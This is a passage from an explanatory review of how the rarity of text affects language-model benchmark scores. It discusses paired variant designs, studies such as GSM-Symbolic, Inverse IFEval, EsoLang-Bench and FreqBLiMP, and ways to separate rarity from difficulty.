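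Model-written problems can be hard, however. Zhu and colleagues produced a set much harder than three earlier training datasets, in which Qwen3-4B solved about 88 percent of the problems. They built the set to train models, and training on it improved Qwen3-4B's scores on most of the benchmarks they tried.

Ratings give even less information about coverage. A judge who reads one question, or compares three, can tell whether each is clear and correct, but not which kinds of question the benchmark lacks. Every question could be rated highly even if the benchmark covered only familiar material. To check coverage, researchers have to compare the distribution of items with a target distribution. They also have to do this when they use model-written inputs to test an explanation of a model's behaviour.

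### Text probability has not been measured directly

Higher text probability could plausibly explain why model-written items are easier, but none of these studies tested this by calculating the items' probability. Gill and colleagues measured accuracy and question length. Yuan and colleagues measured word variety and how similar the questions were in meaning, and Xu and colleagues measured repetition and shared strings of letters. Majurski and Matuszek measured length and similarity, while Zhu and colleagues relied on ratings and accuracy. The 2024 audit compared responses, ratings and meanings.

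The closest evidence is research, cited by Xu and colleagues, that attributes the preference of models used as judges for their own output partly to a preference for text with low perplexity. Repetitive passages in Bemba probably also have low perplexity for the model that wrote them, but Xu and colleagues did not calculate their perplexity.

A direct test would use a separate model to calculate the log probability of human-written and generated items of similar length on the same topics. If text probability caused the difference in difficulty, most of the accuracy gap should disappear between items of equal probability. Researchers would also need to check the answer keys, since wrong labels could produce a gap too.

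## Building and scoring low-probability variants

Human-written and model-written items differ in subject, length and format as well as in text probability, so a comparison between them leaves several explanations open. Researchers can make a cleaner comparison by taking one item and changing it slightly. A low-probability variant asks for the same skill as the original but has a rarer input, answer or rule. The procedure has six steps:

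1. Fix the skill. Write down what someone has to do to answer the item, and keep those steps the same in both versions.
2. Change one thing that affects probability, such as the numbers, the rule, the required format or the wording.
3. Check that the variant still has a single correct answer, and work that answer out afresh.
4. Confirm that the variant is rarer, using counts from a training corpus or the log probability from an open model.
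5. Run both versions with the same prompt, settings and scoring rule.
6. Compare the results item by item.

The fourth step is easy to skip, but a change that looks strange to a person may hardly alter the probability of the text. The studies described below mostly infer rarity from the kind of change they made.

The second and third steps can conflict. A small edit to a word problem can make it ambiguous, and adding a sentence to remove the ambiguity makes the item longer. Variants that are inherently harder are a separate problem.

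### Comparing results pair by pair

Suppose a researcher tests a model on 400 pairs of items, and the results are as follows:

| | Rare version right | Rare version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common version right | 240 | 80 | 320 |
| Common version wrong | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 272 | 128 | 400 |

Accuracy falls from 80 percent to 68 percent. The 12-point drop comes entirely from the pairs in which the two results differ. The model solved only the common version in 20 percent of pairs (p) and only the rare version in 8 percent (q). With n pairs, the drop and its 95 percent margin are

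drop = p − q

margin = 1.96 × √((p + q − (p − q)²) / n)

Here the margin is 1.96 × √((0.28 − 0.0144) / 400), or about 5 points. A researcher who treated the two sets as independent samples would calculate 1.96 × √((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.68 × 0.32) / 400), or about 6 points. Pairing narrows the margin because an item that is hard in one version tends to be hard in the other, and comparing within pairs cancels that shared difficulty. Without pairing, the researcher would need about 570 items of each kind to get the same precision.

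If the change made no difference, the 112 pairs in the table with different results would split about 56 to 56. The actual split of 80 to 32 is about 4.5 standard deviations from even, so chance is a very poor explanation.

Scores would differ within some pairs even if the two versions were identical, because most models' output is partly random. Running the common version twice shows how often this happens. These differences cancel out on average, so they widen the margin of error but don't lower the average score on the low-probability version.

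Variants of the same original question form a cluster, as questions about the same passage do. If 100 questions have 50 variants each, the 5,000 variants form 100 clusters and are not independent tests. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole clusters, or by fitting a regression in which each original question has its own difficulty.

### New values in an old problem

The best-known variants come from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems with 1,319 test questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of these questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables, generated 50 new versions of each, and tested 25 models on them.

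In one of the original questions, a child has 62 toys, of which 31 are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals, 9 are stacking rings and the rest are bouncy balls, so there are 14 balls. A new version might have 200 toys, with 40 blocks, 30 animals and 20 rings, which leaves 110 balls. The steps are the same in both. Software checked that each template was consistent with the original question and answer, and people reviewed ten random versions of each template, as well as any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

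For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the 50 new sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the higher original scores. They also hypothesised that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

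*VarBench* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to GSM8K and three multiple-choice benchmarks. A language model extracted the variables, wrote a function to calculate each answer and proposed a range of values for each variable. People then corrected about 60 percent of the ranges and 15 percent of the functions. They also found seven wrong answers in the original GSM8K.

The two projects obtained very different results for the same models. The GSM-Symbolic ranges in this table run from the worst to the best of the 50 new sets, as read from the published charts:

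| Model | GSM-Symbolic: original | GSM-Symbolic: new values | VarBench: original | VarBench: new values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 91–98% | 81.6% | 62.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 69–81% | 75.8% | 39.4% |

Contamination can't easily explain why scores drop so much more in VarBench than in GSM-Symbolic, because any GSM8K questions that leaked into the training data would have raised the original scores in both projects. The prompts differed, and GSM-Symbolic used only 100 of the questions, but the numbers in the variants are a likelier cause. One original question has a man buying two shirts at $30 each with a 40 percent discount. In the VarBench version, he buys 52 shirts at $13 each with a 59 percent discount. The model set up the calculation correctly but worked out 59 percent of $676 as $401.24 instead of $398.84.

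The model also made errors other than arithmetic mistakes. In another question, a girl receives pocket money every day, buys lollipops and saves the change. The model calculated her savings correctly with the original numbers, but when they were changed to $68 a day for 76 days, it calculated her total spending instead. To find out why scores fell, researchers have to read the model's answers as well as score them.

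GSM-Symbolic variants can also be harder because their numbers are larger. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, points out that the template for the toy question draws the total from 100 to 500, so it could never produce the original 62. The post estimates that the larger numbers alone would lower the chance of getting all three calculations right from 86.6 to 82.1 percent for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. The model's actual score fell by a similar amount, from 88.0 to 82.1 percent. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated drop is only 0.8 points. Both estimates come from one template, so they show that larger numbers could plausibly explain some of the overall drop, but not how much.

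The same article criticises the emphasis that Mirzadeh and colleagues put on the spread of scores across the 50 sets. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on its best and worst sets differed by about 15 points. For a model with 82 percent accuracy, scores on 100 independent questions have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The highest and lowest of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 17 points, so chance alone can explain the spread.

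Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the open models with a paired analysis. Their regression has this form, with P as the probability of a correct answer:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × variant + u

The term "variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, so β₁ measures the effect of the new values. The term u is the difficulty of the template, which an original shares with its 50 versions. The effect of the new values was significant for only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions tended to have larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for the larger numbers, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight.

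They also rewrote the worked examples in the prompt in four ways, two of which asked for a short program instead of a written solution. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of the four new prompts. This could mean that the models had relied on the usual format of GSM8K solutions, or that they are extremely sensitive to formatting.

A non-significant drop may still be real, because 100 original questions give limited precision. An accuracy of 88 percent on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 6.4 points, which is wider than Phi-3.5-mini's 5.9-point drop. Yet Phi-3.5-mini was one of the eight models with a significant change in the paired analysis, which illustrates how much pairing can help.

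The re-evaluation used only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change, each at several strengths, to the same 100 problems. Stronger models handled most changes of format and wording, and only GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed when the problems contained distracting text. School arithmetic with new numbers is therefore no longer a demanding test for leading models, and researchers need harder original problems to study the effect of rarity in them. McCoy and colleagues had to make their tasks harder for o1 for the same reason.

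### A changed rule

Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't change the method for solving it. A bigger change is to replace a rule that is common in the training data with one that is rare. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), for example by asking models to add in base 9 instead of base 10. They also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood the new rule. Without such a check, a researcher can't tell whether a wrong answer comes from misunderstanding the rule or from failing to apply it.

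*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes similar changes to problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. One item asks for the number of divisors of 12. The prime factorisation is 2² × 3, and the usual rule adds 1 to each exponent and multiplies the results, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. The altered item gives a new rule, which adds the results instead, so the answer becomes 3 + 2 = 5. The model factorised 12 correctly but did not apply the new rule and answered 6. Adding two small numbers is no harder than multiplying them, so difficult arithmetic does not explain this error.

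Two Qwen2.5 models scored much lower on altered problems than on standard ones after reinforcement learning on MATH. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 74.8 to 41.2 percent, and the 3-billion-parameter model dropped from 64.2 to 36.0 percent.

The design has two weaknesses. First, only some of the standard problems have an altered version, so the scores do not come from matched pairs. If the problems that were easiest to alter were also unusually hard or easy, the measured drop in scores would be inaccurate. Second, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented the new rules, rewrote the problems and wrote the solutions.

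Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged 93.3 percent unambiguous and 94.7 percent solvable. If no problem had both faults, about 12 percent were faulty. Even if the 7-billion-parameter model failed all of these, they would explain only about 12 of the 33.6 points, subject to sampling error in the 50-problem check.

However, the students' two criteria did not include whether Gemini's answers were correct. This omission matters because Yuan and colleagues found that wrong answer keys were the largest source of self-bias in model-written tests. One altered problem defines average speed as time divided by distance, for a car that travels 120 kilometres in 2 hours. The expected answer is "1/60 km/h", although dividing hours by kilometres gives hours per kilometre. A model that pointed out the contradiction could be marked wrong.

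Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recite what they have memorised instead of reasoning. The divisor example supports this for some errors, and it fits the Bayesian account, in which a strong prior outweighs the information in the question. But the models solved 36 and 41 percent of the altered problems, so they didn't always fall back on the familiar rule. Both models are also small by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the models people used then.

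### An instruction against convention

Some requests are rare because they ask for something developers train models to avoid. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reverses conventions found in instruction-tuning data, such as correct spelling, commented code and answers in neat lists, to create eight types of instruction. Experts wrote the first questions, language models produced many more, and experts reviewed the results. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese.

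One item asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, without numbering, bullet points or paragraph breaks. On English items of this type, OpenAI's o3 scored 68 percent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 29 percent. Other items ask for a sentence with exactly two typing errors, or for code without comments. Another type contains a hidden fault, such as a question asking how many televisions two workshops assemble in 20 days if one makes 36 a day and the other makes 40. The correct answer, 1,520, is missing from the options (1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519), and the model should point this out instead of picking one.

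The name refers to IFEval, an older benchmark of more conventional instructions. Rankings on the two differ considerably:

| Model | Rank on IFEval | Rank on Inverse IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | 9 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 5 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 4 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 (thinking) | 12 | 6 |

Qwen3-235B Instruct ranks 13th in the published chart but 15th in the accompanying text. Either way, a developer who chose a model by its IFEval rank could badly misjudge how it handles unusual requests. Models that reason before answering generally did better. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54 percent on the English questions, compared with 40 percent for the Instruct version.

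These instructions are improbable relative to the instruction-tuning data, but not relative to the Internet text that models learn from first, which has plenty of typing errors and uncommented code. A researcher who looked up such items in a pretraining corpus might wrongly conclude that they were familiar. The relevant data is the developer's own collection of example answers.

Conventions may also differ between developers. GPT-OSS-120B scored 66 percent on faulty questions but 33 percent when it had to give deliberately wrong answers. Claude 4 Opus with reasoning showed the opposite pattern, scoring 30 percent on faulty questions and 90 percent on deliberately wrong answers. A single scale of rarity can't explain both results. Differences in training might, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

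To test whether the models could follow the instructions at all, they drew 32 answers to each question and kept the best. Four of the five models reached or came close to 90 percent. Keeping the best of 32 also counts lucky answers, but the result suggests that many failures reflect a model's usual behavior more than the limits of its ability.

IFEval and Inverse IFEval contain different questions, so the comparison between them is not paired. Their scoring also differs. A program checks the answers in IFEval, while language models judge those in Inverse IFEval and agree with human experts about 98 percent of the time. These differences could explain some of the changes in rank. A paired version would make the same request twice, for example by asking for the ten pieces of advice once as a numbered list and once as a single paragraph.

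### A new wording of the same request

The smallest change alters only the wording and keeps the question, the rule and the answer the same. For example, "What is the capital of France?" can become "Which city is France's capital?" Jo and Wilson used such rewordings to measure the error in a benchmark's average score. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) calculated each question's accessibility, A, which is the probability that a model answers correctly when the wording varies but the meaning does not. They estimate A as the share of tested wordings that the model answers correctly.

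GPT-4.1-mini reworded the questions. Software discarded versions that shared more than 80 percent of their words with the original, and language models rejected versions that changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 97 to 98 percent of 1,072 pairs. Each question had at least five valid wordings.

More than twenty models took part, across six benchmarks. For each model, Faghih and colleagues counted the questions that it answered correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. These are the median shares:

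| Benchmark | Subject | Questions whose result depends on wording |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 55% |
| MMLU | Exam knowledge | 37% |
| GSM8K, MATH-500 and BFCL | Mathematics and use of software tools | 20–24% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 6% |

The models failed most SimpleQA questions in every wording, so rewording could change few of the results. The low figure for SimpleQA therefore does not mean that the models were dependable.

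Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of this. A smaller experiment tested four models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, two answers to different wordings of a question differed more often than two answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 8B's two answers differed 6.6 percent of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2 percent of the time when it changed.

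Two models with the same average can have very different sets of accessibilities, called accessibility profiles. If someone tries k different wordings, the chances of at least one success and of success every time are

at least one success = average of 1 − (1 − A)^k

success every time = average of A^k

Two models can both average 60 percent accuracy but respond differently to rewording. The first answers 60 percent of questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none. The second has a 60 percent chance of answering each wording of any question correctly, independent of the other wordings. With five wordings per question, the first model has a 60 percent chance of answering a random question correctly at least once, and the same chance of answering it correctly every time. For the second model, those chances are 99 percent and 8 percent. The second model is better for someone who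 can check answers and try again, and the first is better for someone who can't.

Real models differ less, but the order can still reverse. On BFCL, the tool-use benchmark, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B had nearly equal averages. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 9.6 points higher when all five attempts had to succeed, but 6.8 points lower when one success was enough.

A language model wrote these alternative wordings and was told to keep them natural and fluent, so many may be about as probable as the originals. Some could be more probable, if the original was clumsy. The results show that wording affects performance, but not that models perform worse on less probable wording.

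A researcher could easily adapt the method to test the effect of rarity. They could calculate the log probability of every wording with an open model, then compare the model's success on the most and least probable wordings of each question. Because each comparison uses the same question, differences in difficulty between questions would not affect the result. The set would also need some deliberately unusual wordings, such as regional phrasing or rambling requests from real users, to cover a wide enough range of probabilities.

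### Contamination, ambiguity and refusals

If a model reliably scores lower on the variants than on the originals, its score on the originals overstates how well it does on the variants. The drop alone does not establish the cause, which could be the variants' rarity, contamination of the originals, or faults in the variants.

Contamination raises the score on the original items but not on the variants, which produces a drop even if rarity has no effect. A third version of each item, newly written but as ordinary as the original, helps separate the two causes. Suppose a model scores 90 percent on the originals, 84 percent on new ordinary items and 72 percent on rare variants. Contamination could then account for 6 of the 18 points, while the other 12 come from whatever distinguishes the variants from the new ordinary items.

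The effect of contamination depends on how a model trained on the items. Chen and colleagues compared models trained on MATH's training questions with models trained on its test questions. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.0 percent on the test questions either way. When it instead learned to imitate the given answers, it scored 23.6 percent after training on the training questions and 64.2 percent after training on the test questions. Questions leaked into the reinforcement learning stage may therefore inflate a score very little, at least for these models. The experiment does not cover leaks during pretraining, which both versions of the model would share.

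Ambiguity, by contrast, lowers the score on the variant. Mirzadeh and colleagues also made GSM-NoOp, a set of problems with added statements that should not affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65 percent in the worst case, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.0 percent.

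Subtracting the small kiwis is a mistake, but some added statements make the question ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original GSM-NoOp problems were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 similar ones. GPT-5.5 judged the added statement truly irrelevant in only 117 of them. In one rejected problem, the added statement was that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which plausibly changes the score. The models' accuracy fell about as much on the full set as in 2024. On the 117 clear problems, it fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

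This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the drop on the new set, but weaker evidence about the original problems, which may have been clearer. The filter could also have made the test too easy, because it removes statements that mislead GPT-5.5, and those may mislead the other models too. A second auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36 percent of the problems, compared with GPT-5.5's 12 percent, and the two agreed only modestly. The drop was still indistinguishable from zero on the larger selection, so the conclusion does not depend on one auditor's judgement. People who had not read the original problems would be better judges than either model.

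A model can also fail a variant without attempting it. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 changes to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. All the models did fairly well when the changes only substituted one meaning for another. Across all 13 changes, average accuracy fell by 53 percent for Nemotron-7B, 47 percent for a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, and 52 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, though Opus's accuracy fell mainly because it refused to answer many of the altered problems. Similarly, Llama 3 8B often returned an empty answer when Długosz and colleagues changed the format of the prompt.

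A score that counts only right answers treats refusals, empty answers and wrong answers alike. Researchers should report the three separately for both versions of each item. If they drop refusals instead, they should drop both versions of an item when the model refuses either one, because otherwise the two scores would cover different questions.

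## Separating rarity from difficulty

A low-probability variant may be harder for reasons other than rarity. Its solution may take more steps, its answer may be longer, or its rare words may each split into several tokens where common words would be single tokens. A model could then score lower on it than on the high-probability version even if both had been equally common in the training data.

Rarity and difficulty both lower a benchmark score, but they lead to different predictions. If rarity is the cause, the model should also struggle with other unfamiliar inputs, including simple ones, and more training on such inputs should help. If difficulty is the cause, the model should handle simple unfamiliar inputs well but struggle just as much with familiar inputs that take as many steps.

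Difficulty is hard to define for a language model, because training affects how hard a task is for the model. One workable definition is the accuracy gap that would remain between two versions of a task if the model had trained equally on both. Outsiders can't measure this gap for a commercial model, so they need indirect controls.

### Four controls

Researchers most often control for difficulty by matching the common and rare versions of a task in length, number of steps and number of tokens. McCoy and colleagues tested seven closely matched pairs of tasks, such as ciphers that shift letters by 12 or 13 places, and found that models did substantially better on the common version in every pair. One weakness of this control is that researchers count the steps a person would take, but the model may use a different method.

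Another control is to give both versions to people. If people do equally well on both and the model does not, the rare version is probably not harder in itself. If people also do worse on the rare version, that is weaker evidence that it is harder in itself, because people learn from experience too and may struggle with a rare word for the same reason a model does. Supplying the missing knowledge, such as a definition of the word, makes the human comparison more informative.

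Researchers can also look for a rare variant that is easier than the common one. GPT-4's failure on a cipher shift of 2, which takes fewer steps than the shift of 3 it could decode, is a good example. A fuller design includes all four combinations of rarity and difficulty. In this invented example, the hard items take twice as many steps as the easy ones:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 95% | 80% |
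| Rare | 85% | 55% |

Accuracy is 40 points lower on rare, hard items than on common, easy ones, and rarity accounts for a little under half of that drop on the log-odds scale. Rarity lowers accuracy by about 1.2 units for both easy and hard items, and the extra steps lower it by about 1.5 units for both common and rare ones. Without the other two cells, a researcher might attribute the whole drop to rarity.

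The strongest control is to train a model further on the rare form. If the gap closes, too little training on that form caused it, and any gap that remains after equal training is due to difficulty. Kandpal and colleagues did the reverse. They deleted documents from a training corpus, and accuracy fell on the same questions. Such experiments are expensive, and researchers can run them only on models they can train.

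### The same problems in obscure programming languages

Programming seems well suited to separating the two causes, because researchers can set the same problem in a common language or a rare one. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems, 20 at each of four difficulty levels, ranging from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. They asked models to solve the problems in five esoteric languages, which people invent as experiments or jokes and rarely use for real work. A program counts as correct only if it passes all six tests for its problem.

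The five models were GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Sharma and Chopra used five prompting methods. The simplest gave the model the problem and a guide to the language, and another added three solved examples. The other three let the model revise its program up to five times. One of these gave it only the interpreter's error messages, another added written criticism from a second model call, and the last divided the work into planning, coding and criticism.

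This table gives the best score that any model and method achieved in each language. The repository counts come from topic tags on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

| Language | How a program works | Tagged repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary named variables and functions | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight commands that change numbers on a tape | 2,028 | 6.2% |
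| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Execution moves around a two-dimensional grid | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions without variables | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | The program reads like a play | 11 | 2.5% |

In the five esoteric languages, the models solved only problems from the easiest level. Adding solved examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points.

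The abstract of the first version of *EsoLang-Bench*, released in March 2026, compared these scores with the 85 to 95 percent that models achieve on standard programming benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain different problems, so the problems could have caused the gap. In a later version, Sharma and Chopra ran the same 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all of them in both languages, and Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 solved 79. The low scores therefore come from the change of language, but the esoteric languages are much harder to use as well as much rarer.

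### Why Brainfuck is hard for anyone

A Brainfuck program works on a row of cells, each of which holds a number from 0 to 255. Its commands move one cell left or right, add or subtract 1, read or print a character, and repeat a block until the current cell reaches zero. Sharma and Chopra print a model's first attempt at adding two integers, `,>,[<+>-]<.`, which looks reasonable. Here is what it does with the input "5 7":

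| Fragment | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `,` | Reads a character into the first cell | 53, the code for "5" |
| `>,` | Moves right and reads the next character | 32, the code for a space |
| `[<+>-]` | Adds 1 to the first cell and subtracts 1 from the second, until the second is zero | The first cell holds 85 |
| `<.` | Moves left and prints the character | "U" |

The loop adds correctly, but the program adds the code for a space to the code for "5" and prints a letter. A correct program has to skip the space, convert characters into numbers, handle minus signs and numbers of several digits, and convert the total back into characters. One of the tests adds 999 and 1, and neither 999 nor the total fits in a cell. Python has all of this built in, but even a programmer who had used Brainfuck every day for years would still have to write code for it.

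Befunge-98 is rarer than Brainfuck by the GitHub counts, but it has commands that read and print whole integers. The five-character program `&&+.@` solves the same problem, except that it prints a space after the sum. These integer commands probably help explain why the models did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck. Across the five languages, scores do not follow the repository counts closely, so rarity alone explains the results poorly.

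Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are hard by design, but argue that difficulty can't be the main cause of the low scores, because AI systems have solved mathematical olympiad problems and improved on long-standing algorithms without scores falling to single digits. This is good evidence that models can solve hard problems, but it does not establish that a model would do as well in Brainfuck as in Python after equal training. Sharma and Chopra concede that a firm causal claim would need a controlled experiment, for example with invented languages that have equally complex syntax but different shares of the training data.

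They did not test how well people do on the problems. One author wrote solutions to most of them using only the guides and the interpreters, which suggests that the problems are solvable but does not show how much effort they take.

Every model scored zero on Whitespace, but this result needs caution. According to the published list, the three solved examples for Whitespace were also benchmark problems, so a model could have scored 3.75 percent by copying them. A typical failed answer contained an English introduction and Markdown formatting, which make a Whitespace program invalid. Sharma and Chopra attribute the failures to the lack of Whitespace programs in training data. Models could also be bad at writing invisible characters in a chat reply, even if they understand the language.

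### Agents that write programs to write programs

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands, on the same problems. It left out Unlambda because the interpreter was slow. The agents could test their programs as often as they liked and had three attempts at the hidden tests for each problem.

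Averaged over the four languages, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 99.7 percent of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9 percent. Both solved every problem in Whitespace. GPT-5.4 had earlier scored zero in that language with the same training data, so the earlier score must have depended heavily on how the model had to produce its answer.

On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often avoided writing code in the language themselves. Opus 4.6 wrote its first solution to the addition problem directly in Brainfuck, and the 1,884-character program failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed. The Python code named the cells and tracked the current position, so Opus 4.6 could reuse it for later problems.

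To find out how much this strategy mattered, Sharma and colleagues required the agents to write Brainfuck directly. GPT-5.4 then solved 29 of the 80 problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. The restriction also removed the agents' general access to the command line, which may explain some of the drop. The strategy did not require Python in particular. When the agents could generate Brainfuck from other languages, GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with JavaScript and 79 with Rust, and Opus 4.6 solved 63 and 55.

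The researchers also tried to pass the strategy on to weaker agents by giving them written advice, either alone or with Python code for common operations such as arithmetic on long numbers. The code contained no solutions to the benchmark's problems.

| Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
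| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The helper code left the models' training unchanged but took over much of the tedious work, and two of the three agents improved greatly. This suggests that they had scored low in large part because keeping track of cells and digits is difficult. Rarity could still have contributed, because the code also contained working patterns for Brainfuck that a model with more practice might have known already.

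### Whether a generated program counts

Whether GPT-5.4 can program in Brainfuck depends on what a person wants to know. An employer who needs working Brainfuck code would reasonably say that it can. Programmers use compilers to turn one language into another, and people still consider them able to program the computer. The agent also had to understand Brainfuck's rules well enough to write and debug a generator, which Haiku 4.5 could not do even with most of the parts supplied.

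The result arguably leaves open whether a model's skill carries over to an unfamiliar language. The agent turned an unfamiliar task into a largely familiar one, so its score depends heavily on its skill in Python. The score of 29 without a generator comes closer to measuring this carryover, although it also reflects Brainfuck's difficulty.

Which score to use depends on the purpose. The accuracies in the bias formula depend on the test conditions as well as the kind of item, so the benchmark should allow the same tools as the situations it is meant to represent. A company whose agents always have an interpreter would greatly underestimate them by using the original EsoLang-Bench scores. Someone who relies on a model's unaided answers could overestimate it by using the agent scores.

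The agent results also show that models with similar scores on a familiar benchmark can perform very differently on unfamiliar languages. The six agents in the study scored between 73.0 and 79.6 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests agents on real faults in popular Python projects, but their averages on the esoteric languages ranged from 11.3 to 99.7 percent. Kimi K2.5 came last on the esoteric languages despite outscoring Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-Bench Verified. Difficulty may contribute to these differences as much as rarity does. Sharma and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks vary unfamiliarity, complexity, program length and access to tools independently.

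### Rare words in grammar tests

Grammar tests allow tighter control, because a researcher can replace a word with a rarer one and leave the grammatical rule unchanged. BLiMP contains pairs of sentences such as "Irene hired that man" and "Irene hired those man", and a model is correct if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) contains new pairs for all 67 of BLiMP's grammatical contrasts, with 1,000 pairs per contrast in each of three frequency bands. The median content word in the rarest band is about 160 times less common than the median content word in the most common band.

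The rarer words made the sentences much less probable for every model, as intended. But the accuracy of the seven base models, which had no instruction tuning, fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from the most common band to the rarest. The drop remained after White and Arase matched the sentences by number of tokens, so the way rare words are split into tokens does not explain it.

They also checked whether unusual word combinations mattered. In the rarest band, 86 percent of grammatically linked word pairs, such as a verb and its object, never appeared in a large corpus of American English, compared with 18 percent in the most common band. A model could hardly have done so well by remembering which words go together.

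The average drop is small, but some tests showed larger ones. White and Arase also asked the models directly whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "yes". With this method, accuracy fell by about 18 points on one test of words such as "himself" and "herself", and by 14 to 15 points on two tests of passive verbs. One of the passive items compares "Splicers weren't readjusted" with "Splicers weren't flounced". The second is wrong because people don't flounce things, and a model can only know this if it has learned how that particular verb is used. Choosing between "that" and "those" only requires recognising whether a noun is singular or plural, which is usually clear from its ending.

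White and Arase then asked three native English speakers to judge 720 of the pairs. On contrasts where the models' accuracy had dropped, the speakers' accuracy fell from 97.7 percent with common words to 87.7 percent with the rarest, and they declined to choose about a third of the time. On contrasts where the models had been stable, the speakers' accuracy stayed near 98 percent. Some of the rare items were therefore harder for people too, or were faulty. When White and Arase kept only items on which at least two speakers had chosen the intended answer, the models' drop on the first group of contrasts shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

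The remaining 4.2 points are good evidence of an effect that faulty items cannot explain. The 2.5 points that disappeared are harder to interpret. Some came from ambiguous sentences, but the speakers often said that they did not know a word, so removing those items may also have removed part of the effect of rarity.

In an earlier version of the experiment, from March 2026, White and Arase's *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation* swapped words in BLiMP's existing sentences instead of generating new ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.7 percent on the original sentences, 72.5 percent when the replacements were common words, and 70.8 percent when they were the rarest words. Most of the nine-point drop therefore came from replacing words at all, perhaps because the new sentences were less natural. Using the rarest words instead of common ones accounted for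 less than two points. Without the common replacements for comparison, the effect of rarity would have looked about five times as large.

Other studies are consistent with the idea that word rarity matters less for general rules than for knowledge of particular words. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (2020) found that a noun's frequency explained no more than 0.1 percent of the variation in performance on ten grammar tasks. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found that performance fell sharply from frequent to rare words. Its items test whether a model has learned the meaning and use of particular rare words, which is probably why the effect was so much larger.

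### Possible events and impossible ones

Models had much more trouble with unlikely events than with unlikely words. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 35 base models assign a higher probability to a possible event than to an impossible one. The sentences describing the two events differ by one word. For example, a doctor, a patient or a guest could discover the cure for a disease, but a medication or a stamp could not.

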